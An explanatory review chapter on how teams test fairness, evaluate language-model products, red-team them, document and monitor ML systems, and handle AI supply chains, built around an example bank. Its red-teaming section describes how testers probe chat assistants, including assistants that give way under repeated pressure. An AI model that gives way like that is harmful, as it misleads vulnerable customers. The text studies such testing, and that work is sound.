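Deng and colleagues conclude that fairness testing has moved from improvised checks towards established procedures, but that the change is incomplete. In studies up to 2022, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public incident or because one person insisted. Since 2023, more participants have described company procedures and regular use of toolkits. For example, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported that many fairness specialists had built dedicated pipelines, which run the tests in a fixed series of steps.

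Enough separate studies describe this change to make it believable, at least for companies that employ specialists. But specialists are the most likely to have such a pipeline, so their accounts are weak evidence about ordinary product teams. Lack of time could also still keep tests shallow.

The interviews that Boufaied and colleagues published in December 2025 were less encouraging. Some participants used several of the measures in the bank's table, and one used Fairlearn to compare fairness with accuracy. But ten of the 26 reported no formal technique for promoting fairness, and at least seven relied on general performance measures, such as accuracy, to judge fairness. In the bank's example, measuring only accuracy would have missed the gap in approval rates. Only some of the participants worked in industry, so these counts don't show what is typical there either.

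Practitioners' understanding of fairness seems to have improved less than their procedures for testing it. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025, most recently by Cinca and colleagues, in which people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't know the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. On the bank's figures, the loan model fails one of these tests and passes the other. Practitioners also confused methods that change the training process with those that adjust the outputs afterwards. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that even people responsible for this work often lack the necessary expertise.

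A team can run the same fairness testing script before every release without discussing or understanding what it measures. Studies from 2021 and 2022 of finance, healthcare and human resources found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people who knew how to do it.

Routine testing is still useful because it makes a team look for gaps before customers complain and produces figures that a more knowledgeable colleague can question. But a team used to unit tests may treat a fairness threshold as another check to pass. If the bank blocked any release with a ratio below 0.8, its model, with a ratio of 0.79, would fail. A tester could make it pass by approving any four more people in group B, whether or not they would repay.

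## How do teams evaluate products built on language models?

Suppose the bank adds a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about loans. Another company supplies the language model, while the bank's team writes the prompt and gives the model access to the bank's policy documents. A customer who has missed two payments asks what to do. A good reply could explain how to request a payment break, suggest calling the bank, or ask how much the customer owes. Telling the customer to put the payments on a credit card could make the debt worse.

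The team can't test the assistant the way it tested the loan model, because no record lists every acceptable reply to a customer. The assistant may also answer the same question well one day and badly the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. And if the supplier updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

### How 19 practitioners evaluate their products

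van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. Their employers ranged from tiny startups to very large companies, and their products included a tool that writes up clinical conversations and a creative writing assistant. Most used models from other companies. The researchers identified ten practices.

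| Practice | Participants (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting user feedback | 17 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons |
| Working with experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Turning broad goals into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
| Choosing measures | 14 | One score that colleagues can understand |
| Running automated tests | 13 | Software compares outputs with reference texts |
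| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | Designers and engineers compare definitions |
| Trying the product informally | 12 | A designer judges whether a character sounds real |
| Making tests reusable | 11 | A team builds an internal test platform |
| Arguing for time and money | 10 | A team makes a case for continued funding |
| Documenting methods | 6 | A team records what each measure means |

Practitioners call the informal trials "vibe checks", and one participant described them as "irreplaceable". These checks can be fairly systematic. The designer of the writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, considered how each result would sound aloud, and gave it a mark in a spreadsheet. A data scientist used vibe checks to learn what to look for, then generated many more outputs under different settings for users to rate.

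Participants had less success with automated tests. One participant called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. The bank would have the same problem, since a model's score on university exam questions is weak evidence that it will apply the bank's rules on missed payments.

People relied on reading outputs before current models existed. van der Maden and colleagues cite an older study of text-generation systems by Zhou and colleagues, in which 71% of a mainly academic sample trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. Zhou and colleagues treated this as a phase that would end when better measures arrived. van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement may be a necessary response to how language models behave. That is plausible for qualities such as humour or tone. But their study didn't compare teams that use vibe checks with teams that don't,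 so the interviews can't show how many problems these checks catch or miss.

### Collecting cases and writing criteria

A more systematic evaluation starts with a set of test cases. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams behind 20 agents already serving real users. Fifteen teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

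Four of the five teams that had built a benchmark adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in several industries followed much the same routine. They started with a small set of questions and expert-approved answers, collected real conversations, and had experts review new cases before adding them to the set.

The bank could start with the questions its call centre gets most often. Few of them would probably come from customers in serious trouble or customers who don't know the right financial terms, so the team would have to look for those cases deliberately. Some participants in the van der Maden study had tested only the "happy path", in which everything goes as expected.

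The team then has to decide what makes an answer good. A requirement such as "the answer must be helpful" is as hard to test as "the model must be fair". One participant held a meeting about this and found that colleagues were "talking about completely different things". They settled on groundedness, meaning that the customer's own documents support the answer, partly because it drew the fewest objections. But a grounded answer can still be bad. The bank's assistant could quote the late-fee policy accurately to a customer in difficulty and never mention payment breaks.

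Criteria also tend to change once people start reading outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift", and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) uses the term to explain why tools that require all the criteria in advance are poorly suited to the work. A rater at the bank might reward long, thorough answers at first, then decide after fifty of them that worried customers need short ones. The new criterion may be better, but the rater has to rescore the first fifty answers before comparing them with the rest.

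### People as raters

Raters can be unreliable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave credit for dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. They still disagreed with one another in the third round, after the researchers had simplified the task.

Some disagreement between raters is worth keeping. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues about a chatbot that its developers thought was fine but a younger Black woman found patronising. Averaging her rating with the others might have hidden the problem, just as overall accuracy can hide a gap between groups. The bank could have several people rate the same answers and ask why their ratings differ. The criterion may be vague, or the answer may suit some customers and not others.

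Feedback buttons take less effort but are less informative. A participant who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and that a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Watching people use the product can also correct developers' assumptions. In one session, the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

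### A second model as judge

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so some teams have another language model judge them. They give it the question, the answer and the criteria, and ask for a score or a verdict. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 31 of whom reported how they evaluated a deployed agent. Of these, 23 used human checking, 16 used a model as judge, and 12 used both. According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who used human evaluation at all.

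All the interviewed teams that used a judge also had people review answers. Two of them sent experts the answers for which the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is important because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Language models can judge outputs reasonably well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, although reliability varied with the task, the criteria and the model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report that at Microsoft, model judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

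A team therefore has to test its judge against people's ratings, but overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose the bank's staff read 200 answers and find six harmful ones. A judge that approves everything will agree with them 97% of the time and miss every harmful answer. The team needs to measure the share of harmful answers the judge catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Six harmful answers are too few to measure the first share, so the team would have to add more answers known to be harmful to the test.

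Adding a second judge doesn't replace this check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, for example because they all rate fluent answers above accurate ones. It recommends testing whether the order and style of the answers affect a judge's verdict. The bank could swap the order of two answers and see whether the verdict changes.

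Tests for social bias seem rare. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found only one study that checked an LLM judge for bias by race, gender or socioeconomic status.

The judge can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by replacing the judge with a smaller model, or by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it is torn between two. Either change could lower a product's scores even though the product is the same. The bank can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of answers that people have rated and having the judge score them again from time to time.

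### Is three harmful answers better than six?

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can mislead. Suppose the assistant gives six harmful answers in 200 trials, then three in another 200 after the team changes the prompt. The harmful rate appears to have halved, but the difference could be due to chance.

| Version | Harmful answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
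| New prompt | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |

The interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. These come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the old prompt, p is 0.03 and n is 200, so the interval is 3.9% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

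The two intervals overlap a great deal, but comparing the versions directly is clearer. If the prompts were equally safe, each of the nine harmful answers would be about as likely to come from one version as from the other, like a coin flip. Nine coin flips split six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time, so the team can't call the new prompt safer on this evidence, though it may be.

The bank would need about 1,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 1.5%. Even if the new prompt had produced no harmful answers in 200 trials, its true rate could still plausibly be nearly 2%.

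These calculations treat the trials as independent. If the team asked 20 questions ten times each, all six harmful answers might have come from one question. The team would then have learned a lot about that question but little about the others that customers ask, and the interval would be too narrow.

Sampling error also affected the loan model's approval rates. A language model adds variation between repeated runs of the same case, so the team has to choose how many questions to ask and how many times to ask each one.

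### Testing again after every change

An average score can rise even when some answers have become worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

Average scores rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models answered many of the questions correctly only some of the time, so an update would probably change fewer results in a product whose model nearly always succeeds. The bank should still check whether the new model does worse on questions about missed payments.

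The scoring rule also affected the result. On the instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it under scoring that allowed small differences in format. Such differences could break a product that passes the output to another program, but a customer reading a chat reply might never notice them.

Conventional software developers have used suites of regression tests for decades. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning such a suite whenever the model, the prompt, the document search or the documents change substantially. The team checks the new answers for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or a weaker refusal to give dangerous advice. The answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

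Replacing a model is easier than building the first version in one respect, because the old model's output already provides a standard of acceptable quality, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). The work can still be slow. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first move to a new model took the company Tursio a couple of months, and that a structured routine of tests and prompt changes cut this to a couple of weeks.

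In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70.4% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task.

Public code gives a similar impression, and it doesn't depend on what people tell researchers. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 code changes that appeared to replace retired models. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. But developers may test without mentioning it, and two people who checked a sample of the changes agreed that only 62% were genuine moves to another model. Serban and colleagues' earlier survey of machine-learning teams also found that regression tests were neglected.

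### When a score doesn't show what to fix

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap and trace it to two causes.

Evaluation results can be ambiguous. One team received a complaint that its chatbot seemed patronising, but couldn't tell from the complaint whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

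Even a precise evaluation result may have many possible causes. Suppose a bank's assistant tells a customer that a payment break can last six months when the limit is three. The search may have found an outdated policy or the policy for mortgages, or it may have found the right document and the model misread it. One participant, faced with so many settings, asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another had pressed colleagues on what they would do if the groundedness score fell to 0.5, and the best answer was that they would monitor for trends.

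Participants described four other difficulties: agreeing on an evaluation's purpose (10 people), defining what counts as good (13), choosing a method (13), and working within technical or staffing limits (10). Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had documented these four, but present the results-actionability gap as new.

But the gap has clear precedents in the fairness problems that Holstein and colleagues' participants didn't know how to fix and the entanglement that Amershi and colleagues described. Teams now have less control over the system. The bank could inspect its loan records and retrain the loan model, but it usually can't inspect the training data of a supplier's language model or retrain it. It has to work on the prompt, the search and the other parts around the model.

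van der Maden and colleagues recommend three strategies based on what more successful teams did:

- **Plan the evaluation with the product.** For each part of the system, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice, and what it could change in response. One participant listed outcomes to avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test pointed to something specific.
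- **Keep a record of what people learn.** Teams log their informal observations, meet regularly to update the criteria, and ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong as well as to mark it.
- **Change one thing at a time.** The team alters only the prompt, for example, then measures the effect before it touches anything else.

This advice is reasonable and needs no new software. If the bank saved the documents its assistant retrieved with each answer, it could at least tell whether an error came from a failed search or from misreading the documents. But the support for these strategies comes from participants' own accounts, and the study didn't test them. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a fault caused by a combination of settings, like the one a participant described. And if each trial is small, the team may keep a change because harmful answers fell from six to three, when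 the drop could be due to chance.

The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the participants may care more about evaluation than most practitioners. The participants spoke in early 2025, and better tools for tracing failures could have narrowed the gap since. Still, 17 of 19 people in very different jobs described the same difficulty, so it is unlikely to be limited to a few badly run teams.

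### Red teaming

Prepared test cases cover the problems a team has already thought of. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail or cause harm, partly to find problems nobody has listed. The method came from military exercises and was familiar in computer security before teams used it to look for social harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to a Microsoft team that has red-teamed more than 100 generative AI products. In their experience, a conventional security flaw is usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to grade by severity. But when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know why or how often it would do so again, and people may disagree about how harmful it is.

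One team combines the search for failures with repeated trials. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the images by hand. It has also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, and it argues that a harmful output is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

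A red team's success rate does not estimate how often ordinary customers will see a failure. If testers got harmful advice from the bank's assistant in 30 of 100 determined attempts, the rate among customers could be far lower, though it could be higher for a group the testers never considered.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) describe less favourable working conditions, based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, several of them university researchers. Testing often started only after the software was finished, when serious problems would be expensive to fix. One tester's manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at disturbing material.

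Few of these red teamers used research on real users, and they gave vague answers when the interviewers asked whom they were protecting. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. It is easy to check outputs against such a list, but the bank's assistant could give ruinous advice about debt without using any of the listed terms.

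The two studies also differ on automation. Eleven of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The Microsoft team relies heavily on its own software to generate and score large numbers of tests, but leaves the harder judgements to people. Resources may explain much of this difference, because few companies can build a tool around their own red team's work.

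Red teamers may also end test conversations too early. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, and 19 focused on single prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak direct evidence about product teams. But companies can adopt public collections, and single-prompt tests would miss an assistant that gives sound advice at first but yields when a desperate customer keeps asking.

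*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A broader exercise at the bank would also examine what happens around the assistant, such as whether a customer in trouble can reach staff.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of red teaming and repair, because a repair can create a new problem. If the bank stopped its assistant from discussing missed payments at all, the harmful answers would disappear from the next test, but the customer who had missed two payments would get no help.

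## What must be documented and monitored, and who can see it?

A year after the bank releases its loan model, a refused applicant complains, and a manager asks why the bank turned them down. Under the old income rule, the team could have answered by rerunning the rule as it stood on the day of the refusal. Its version-control system keeps every past version of the code, along with who changed it, when, and usually a short note about why.

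Version control is less useful for the loan model because the code it stores is mostly the training program, which will produce a different model from different records. Some of the Microsoft teams that Amershi and colleagues studied in 2019 therefore tagged each model with the data used to train it. But even a correct tag doesn't show what the records leave out or why the team used them.

| What someone may need to know | Income rule | Loan model |
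|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour came from | The line of code that sets $40,000 | Who collected the loan records, which years they cover and which customers are missing |
| Labels | None, since the rule doesn't learn from examples | Who marked each loan as repaid, and whether two missed payments counted as a failure |
| Intended use | Personal loans | Personal loans, with a warning that nobody has tested the model on mortgages |
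| Test results | $39,999 fails and $40,000 passes | Approval and error rates for each group, and how many people were in each test |
| Known failures | Faults listed in the bug tracker | Kinds of applicants, such as students, for whom the model performs poorly |
| Decisions | A note attached to the code change | Why the team chose its fairness measure, its tolerance and its cut-off, and who agreed |

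A bank that cared only about profit would still need to know where its records came from and how staff labelled them. Test results by group matter mainly to a team that is accountable for its effects on people. Conventional teams often neglect the last row too. They might write "raise threshold to $40,000" without giving the reason.

People have to write much of this documentation by hand. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) points out that tools can generate documentation from source code. But the model pages on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, contain trained models and configuration files instead of source code.

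### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers and companies have proposed standard documents for this information. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a trained model, and a system card describes the whole product around it. According to *ABOUT ML* (2019), most templates focus on where data came from, while those for models and systems add questions about the system's purpose and design.

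| Document | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | The records cover personal loans from 2010 to 2023 and include only people the bank accepted. "Income" means salary before 2015 and salary plus bonuses afterwards. The credit department maintains the records. |
| Model card | The model estimates repayment of personal loans. In testing it approved 80% of repayers in both groups, but 56% of everyone in group A and 44% of everyone in group B. It performs poorly for students. |
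| System card | A second model reads payslips and passes the income to the loan model. The system approves anyone with an estimated repayment chance of at least 60%. Loan officers can override a refusal, and applicants can appeal. |

AI companies also use the name "system card" for the safety reports they publish with new models. A system card is useful to the bank because some faults arise between components. If the payslip model reads every income 10% too low, the datasheet and the loan model's card could both be accurate without revealing the problem.

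Datasheets and model cards go out of date easily. *Symphony* (2022) notes that they are separate from the data and models they describe, so people have to update them by hand. If a bank retrained its loan model every night, the model card would describe the previous model each morning until someone updated it.

### From patchy notes to job targets

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies from 2018 to 2022 and reported that documentation for responsible AI was often missing, mainly because companies didn't recognise its importance or reward people for it. One of these studies, by Heger and colleagues (2022), found that practitioners documented data in a piecemeal and narrow way, with little connection to goals such as fairness or transparency. In another, by Passi and Jackson (2018), teams hadn't properly recorded how they built a model's inputs or chose its performance measures, which made the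 results ambiguous and the outputs hard to explain.

Poor documentation is also an old complaint in conventional software, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes when discussing a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. The study identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use. In that study, the documentation for public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

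Missing notes about data can do more damage than missing notes about code, because a programmer can still read undocumented code, however slowly. If "income" changed its meaning in the bank's loan records in 2015 and nobody noted it, a data scientist who inherits those records can't detect the change from the numbers alone.

More recent studies describe standard procedures and staff whose job includes documentation. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' key performance indicators, the targets their employers judge them by, now include good documentation for continuous model evaluation. This would be a real change in incentives, but the evidence for it is thin. The review cites two papers, one about how practitioners learn responsible AI at work and the other about involving domain experts in generating data, so it can't show how common such targets are. A target could also encourage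 people to produce documentation just to meet it.

The same review lists several remaining problems, including standards that differ between teams, unclear ownership and models that change faster than people can update the documents. Ownership is difficult because the knowledge is spread across different groups. At the bank, data engineers know where the records came from, data scientists know the test results, and loan officers know which refusals look wrong. Unless someone has the job of collecting all this, each group can reasonably assume that another will do it.

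Even a complete model card can mislead if colleagues measure performance differently. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes a team in which every engineer had a slightly different version of the main evaluation program, so their accuracy figures weren't necessarily comparable. The company eventually standardised the program.

Automation can help document rapid changes. The bank's training script could record the date, data version and test results of each run. But it couldn't record why the team lowered the cut-off or that a loan officer had objected.

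### Why an unchanged model can get worse

If nobody retrains the loan model, it will give the same estimate for the same application five years from now. Its decisions can still get worse, because the applicants and the economy change.

Suppose a bank's lending model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. When 60% of applicants would repay, about 14% of the bank's new loans go unpaid. Then a recession cuts the share of applicants who would repay to 40%. Even if the model's approval rates for the two groups stay the same, about 27% of new loans now go unpaid. The model's accuracy is 80% in both periods, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy wouldn't show the increase in unpaid loans.

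Applicants may also adapt to the model. If a popular website advises people to pay off their credit cards with money borrowed from family just before they apply, low debt becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay. People can also exploit the income rule, for example by overstating their salary, but the bank knows which figure they have a reason to overstate.

The bank may not notice either change for a long time because its labels arrive late. It can't be sure who has repaid a three-year loan until three years have passed, although missed payments give some earlier warning. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

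This delay affects which fairness measures the bank can monitor. If it knows applicants' groups, it can compare overall approval rates on the day it makes the decisions. Equal opportunity depends on who would repay, so the bank has to wait years to check it, and even then can't count the applicants it refused who would have repaid. The measure the bank can check soonest may therefore not be the one the team considers fairest.

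### What engineers do after release

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022 about running machine-learning systems in fields including banking, advertising and self-driving cars. They recruited through their own networks and online communities for people who do this work. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) also reports 18 interviews, apparently the same ones.

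Late labels were the most common data problem. An engineer in finance said feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another participant's company had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data. Those who worked on recommendations had less trouble because they could see almost immediately whether a user clicked.

Participants were less worried about gradual changes in the data because they retrained their models often, some every hour and others every few months. None had a scientific method for choosing the schedule. Missing or corrupted data caused them more trouble. Frequent retraining works best when labels arrive quickly, so it would help the bank less. Even if the bank retrained every night, it would have almost no repayment results for this month's borrowers.

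Many participants had automatic alerts for unusual data, but false alarms were so common that people started to ignore the alerts. One engineer said about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. False alarms add up when a team tracks many measurements. If the bank tracks 100 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Less sensitive alerts will produce fewer false alarms but may miss a real fault.

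When a model failed, teams often went back to an older version or added hand-written rules. One customer-support chatbot could invent a business's opening hours, so its team blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time. This was faster than retraining the model, but the team also had to maintain a growing collection of filters.

Conventional teams also have engineers on call, fallback versions and alerts. But a faulty program often crashes or produces an obvious error, while a faulty model may keep producing believable answers. One engineer remembered a code change that had reversed the correct answers in some training data. A colleague happened to spot it while reading the code. The engineer could think of no other way the team would have found it, because it would have made the model only slightly less accurate.

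The study was about keeping systems working, and participants often judged success by business measures such as clicks and subscriptions. A bank could copy all their methods and still not notice that its model had begun to refuse more women, unless it separately tracked refusals by gender.

### Incidents and complaints

On-call engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study wrote incident reports at the end of their one- or two-week shifts. Ten of the 18 participants described a central queue of faults, which was often too long for the team to handle promptly. At one company, three people met every week to review the model's failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data resembling those failures for future tests.

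In more recent studies, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly record incidents that users report and build internal databases of failures. Some work with customer-service staff to include complaints in formal audits. For the bank, a useful record would include the model version, the applicant's data, what went wrong and what the team changed. Without the model version, the team couldn't tell whether an old complaint still applied.

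However, complaints are a poor guide to unfairness. A woman whom the bank wrongly refuses can't see that the model approves similar men. Deng and colleagues also found that teams often rely on customer-support channels that weren't designed to detect unfairness or other harms. They add that AI companies lack the structured incident reviews that safety-critical industries use to learn from each other's failures.

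Privacy rules limit what teams can investigate. To look into a complaint, the bank must have kept the applicant's income, debts and payslip, which raises the same dilemma as recording applicants' ethnicity. In healthcare, every study in the review reported that developers struggled to share internal data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance rules. Cost also limits teams, since outside experts are expensive and someone has to pay the staff who read complaints and label new cases. The experts also have little time.

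### What a buyer can't see

If the bank buys its payslip reader from another company, neither company could write a complete system card by itself. The supplier knows how it trained the reader but may not know that a bank uses the readings to refuse loans. The bank doesn't know whose payslips the supplier used for training.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests that suppliers withhold what they know about risks mostly to protect commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise only when components interact, and these may be unknown to every supplier. With language models, several companies in a chain can each add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each company can see only the instructions it added.

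Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they often felt the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their agency, capability or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus attribute this to modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts so that nobody needs to understand how every part works. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it separates people from the information they need to judge whether a dataset is biased or how a customer might misuse a product.

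This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to many conventional programs too. But the interviews can't show that modularity is the main cause, because an engineer who knew everything about a supplier's data might still say that ethics was someone else's job.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but often nothing further along the chain. The paper makes a legal and conceptual argument and includes no interviews, so Deng and colleagues are mistaken when they write that interviews with practitioners documented this horizon.

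That leaves less direct evidence from practitioners than the review suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes evidence on relationships between companies in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

The argument is still useful. Cobbe and colleagues reason that a supplier can't foresee every use of its model and a customer can't inspect how the supplier built it. As a result, often nobody knows enough to assess the risks reliably. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such systems. This probably goes too far, because even without knowing how the payslip reader works, the bank can measure how often its complete lending system refuses people who would have repaid, at least on past records. But if it finds a problem, it may be unable to locate the cause.

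The bank may also be unable to fix the problem by itself. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. If the payslip reader misreads one employer's payslips, the bank can turn it off, reconsider the applicants it wrongly refused and compensate them. Only the supplier can retrain the reader, and a small customer may have little power to make it do so.

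### Explanations that pass between companies

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when each company explains only its own part of a system. The study's results come from mathematical proofs and computer experiments, although Deng and colleagues' review mentions what "participants" in the study said.

Suppose the supplier tells the bank that every extra $1,000 on a payslip raises the reading by $900. The bank estimates that every extra $1,000 in the reading adds two percentage points to an applicant's predicted chance of repayment. It multiplies the two effects and tells the applicant that another $1,000 of pay would add 1.8 points.

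Both effects are estimates, like those LIME produces. If each is 10% too high, the combined figure is 21% too high. With a chain of five such estimates, it would be 61% too high. Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

In simulations with small neural networks trained on artificial data, the combined explanations agreed less with explanations calculated from the whole system as the chains became longer and each model relied on more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanations would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

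The experiment can't show how large these errors are in real products. The bank could also avoid them by sending altered payslips through the whole system and observing the results, but this could take hundreds or thousands of paid requests for each explanation.

Hopkins and colleagues also considered what happens when a company adapts a supplier's model with its own data. If the supplier had trained the model so that its outputs didn't depend on sex, the company could undo this, deliberately or not, and might find it harder to meet its own goals for accuracy or fairness. No one could tell from the adapted model which company's choices had caused a particular behaviour. They compare the model's ingredients to those of a blended soup, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape when taken apart.

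### How does this compare with using a code library?

Conventional developers have relied on other people's software for decades, often libraries of ready-made code. Cobbe and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum, who observed in 1996 that such components made it harder to hold anyone accountable. She also noted that software vendors claimed ownership of their products while denying responsibility for the harm they caused. AI suppliers' contracts continue this practice.

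How much the bank can see and control depends on what kind of component it uses and who runs it.

| Component | Can the bank keep using the same version? | What can the bank inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code library | Yes, on its own computers | Every line of code, and usually the history of changes |
| Conventional online service, such as address lookup | Only while the supplier offers it | Inputs, outputs and the supplier's documentation |
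| Downloaded model | Yes, on its own computers | The model's weights, but often not its training data |
| Model on the supplier's computers | Only while the supplier offers it | Inputs, outputs and the supplier's documentation |

The bank loses control over which version it uses when a supplier runs the component, whether or not the component learns from data. Online services in general have this problem, which Cobbe and colleagues trace to changes in how companies develop and distribute software. Learning from data adds a different problem, because the bank may be unable to read how a model makes decisions even after downloading it.

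Some remedies would give buyers more information. One scientist whom Lu and colleagues interviewed thought certificates for AI components would help if they followed a common standard, and another pointed out that aircraft makers can already buy certified hardware. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers, in turn, ask customers what they intend to do with a model, much as banks have to check who their customers are.

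A supplier's certificate or model card would help the bank choose a payslip reader. But it would describe the version the supplier had tested on the supplier's data, so the bank would still need to check the reader on its own applicants' payslips, and again after each update.

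## Who does the responsible AI work, and how do the roles work together?

A conventional software team at the bank might include a product manager who decides what the lending system should do, developers who write the code, testers who check it, and operations staff who keep it running. These roles are nearly enough for the income rule, but the loan model, the payslip reader and the chat assistant require people with other skills.

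| Added role | What this person might contribute at the bank | What this person usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Trains the loan model and measures its errors | Which records, inputs and type of model to use |
| Machine-learning engineer | Turns the trained model into a service that the lending system can call | How to deploy, retrain and monitor it |
| Responsible AI specialist | Looks for possible harms and advises teams on reducing them | Which harms need attention |
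| User researcher | Interviews applicants and watches them use the system | Whom to study and what to ask |
| Policy and compliance staff | Work out what lending and privacy law require | Which uses of customer data are acceptable |
| Domain expert, such as a loan officer | Explains which refusals look wrong | Whether a particular output makes sense |
| Data annotator | Marks the income on scanned payslips so that the reader can learn from them | The label for each payslip, following someone else's instructions |

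Job titles overlap, and one person at a small company may do several of these jobs. A bank that cared only about profit would still need the data scientist, the engineer and the annotators. Only the responsible AI specialist's job exists purely because the bank accepts a duty to the people it affects. User researchers, compliance staff and domain experts also work on conventional software, but they have new questions to answer when the software uses a learned model.

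### Where data scientists and software engineers collide

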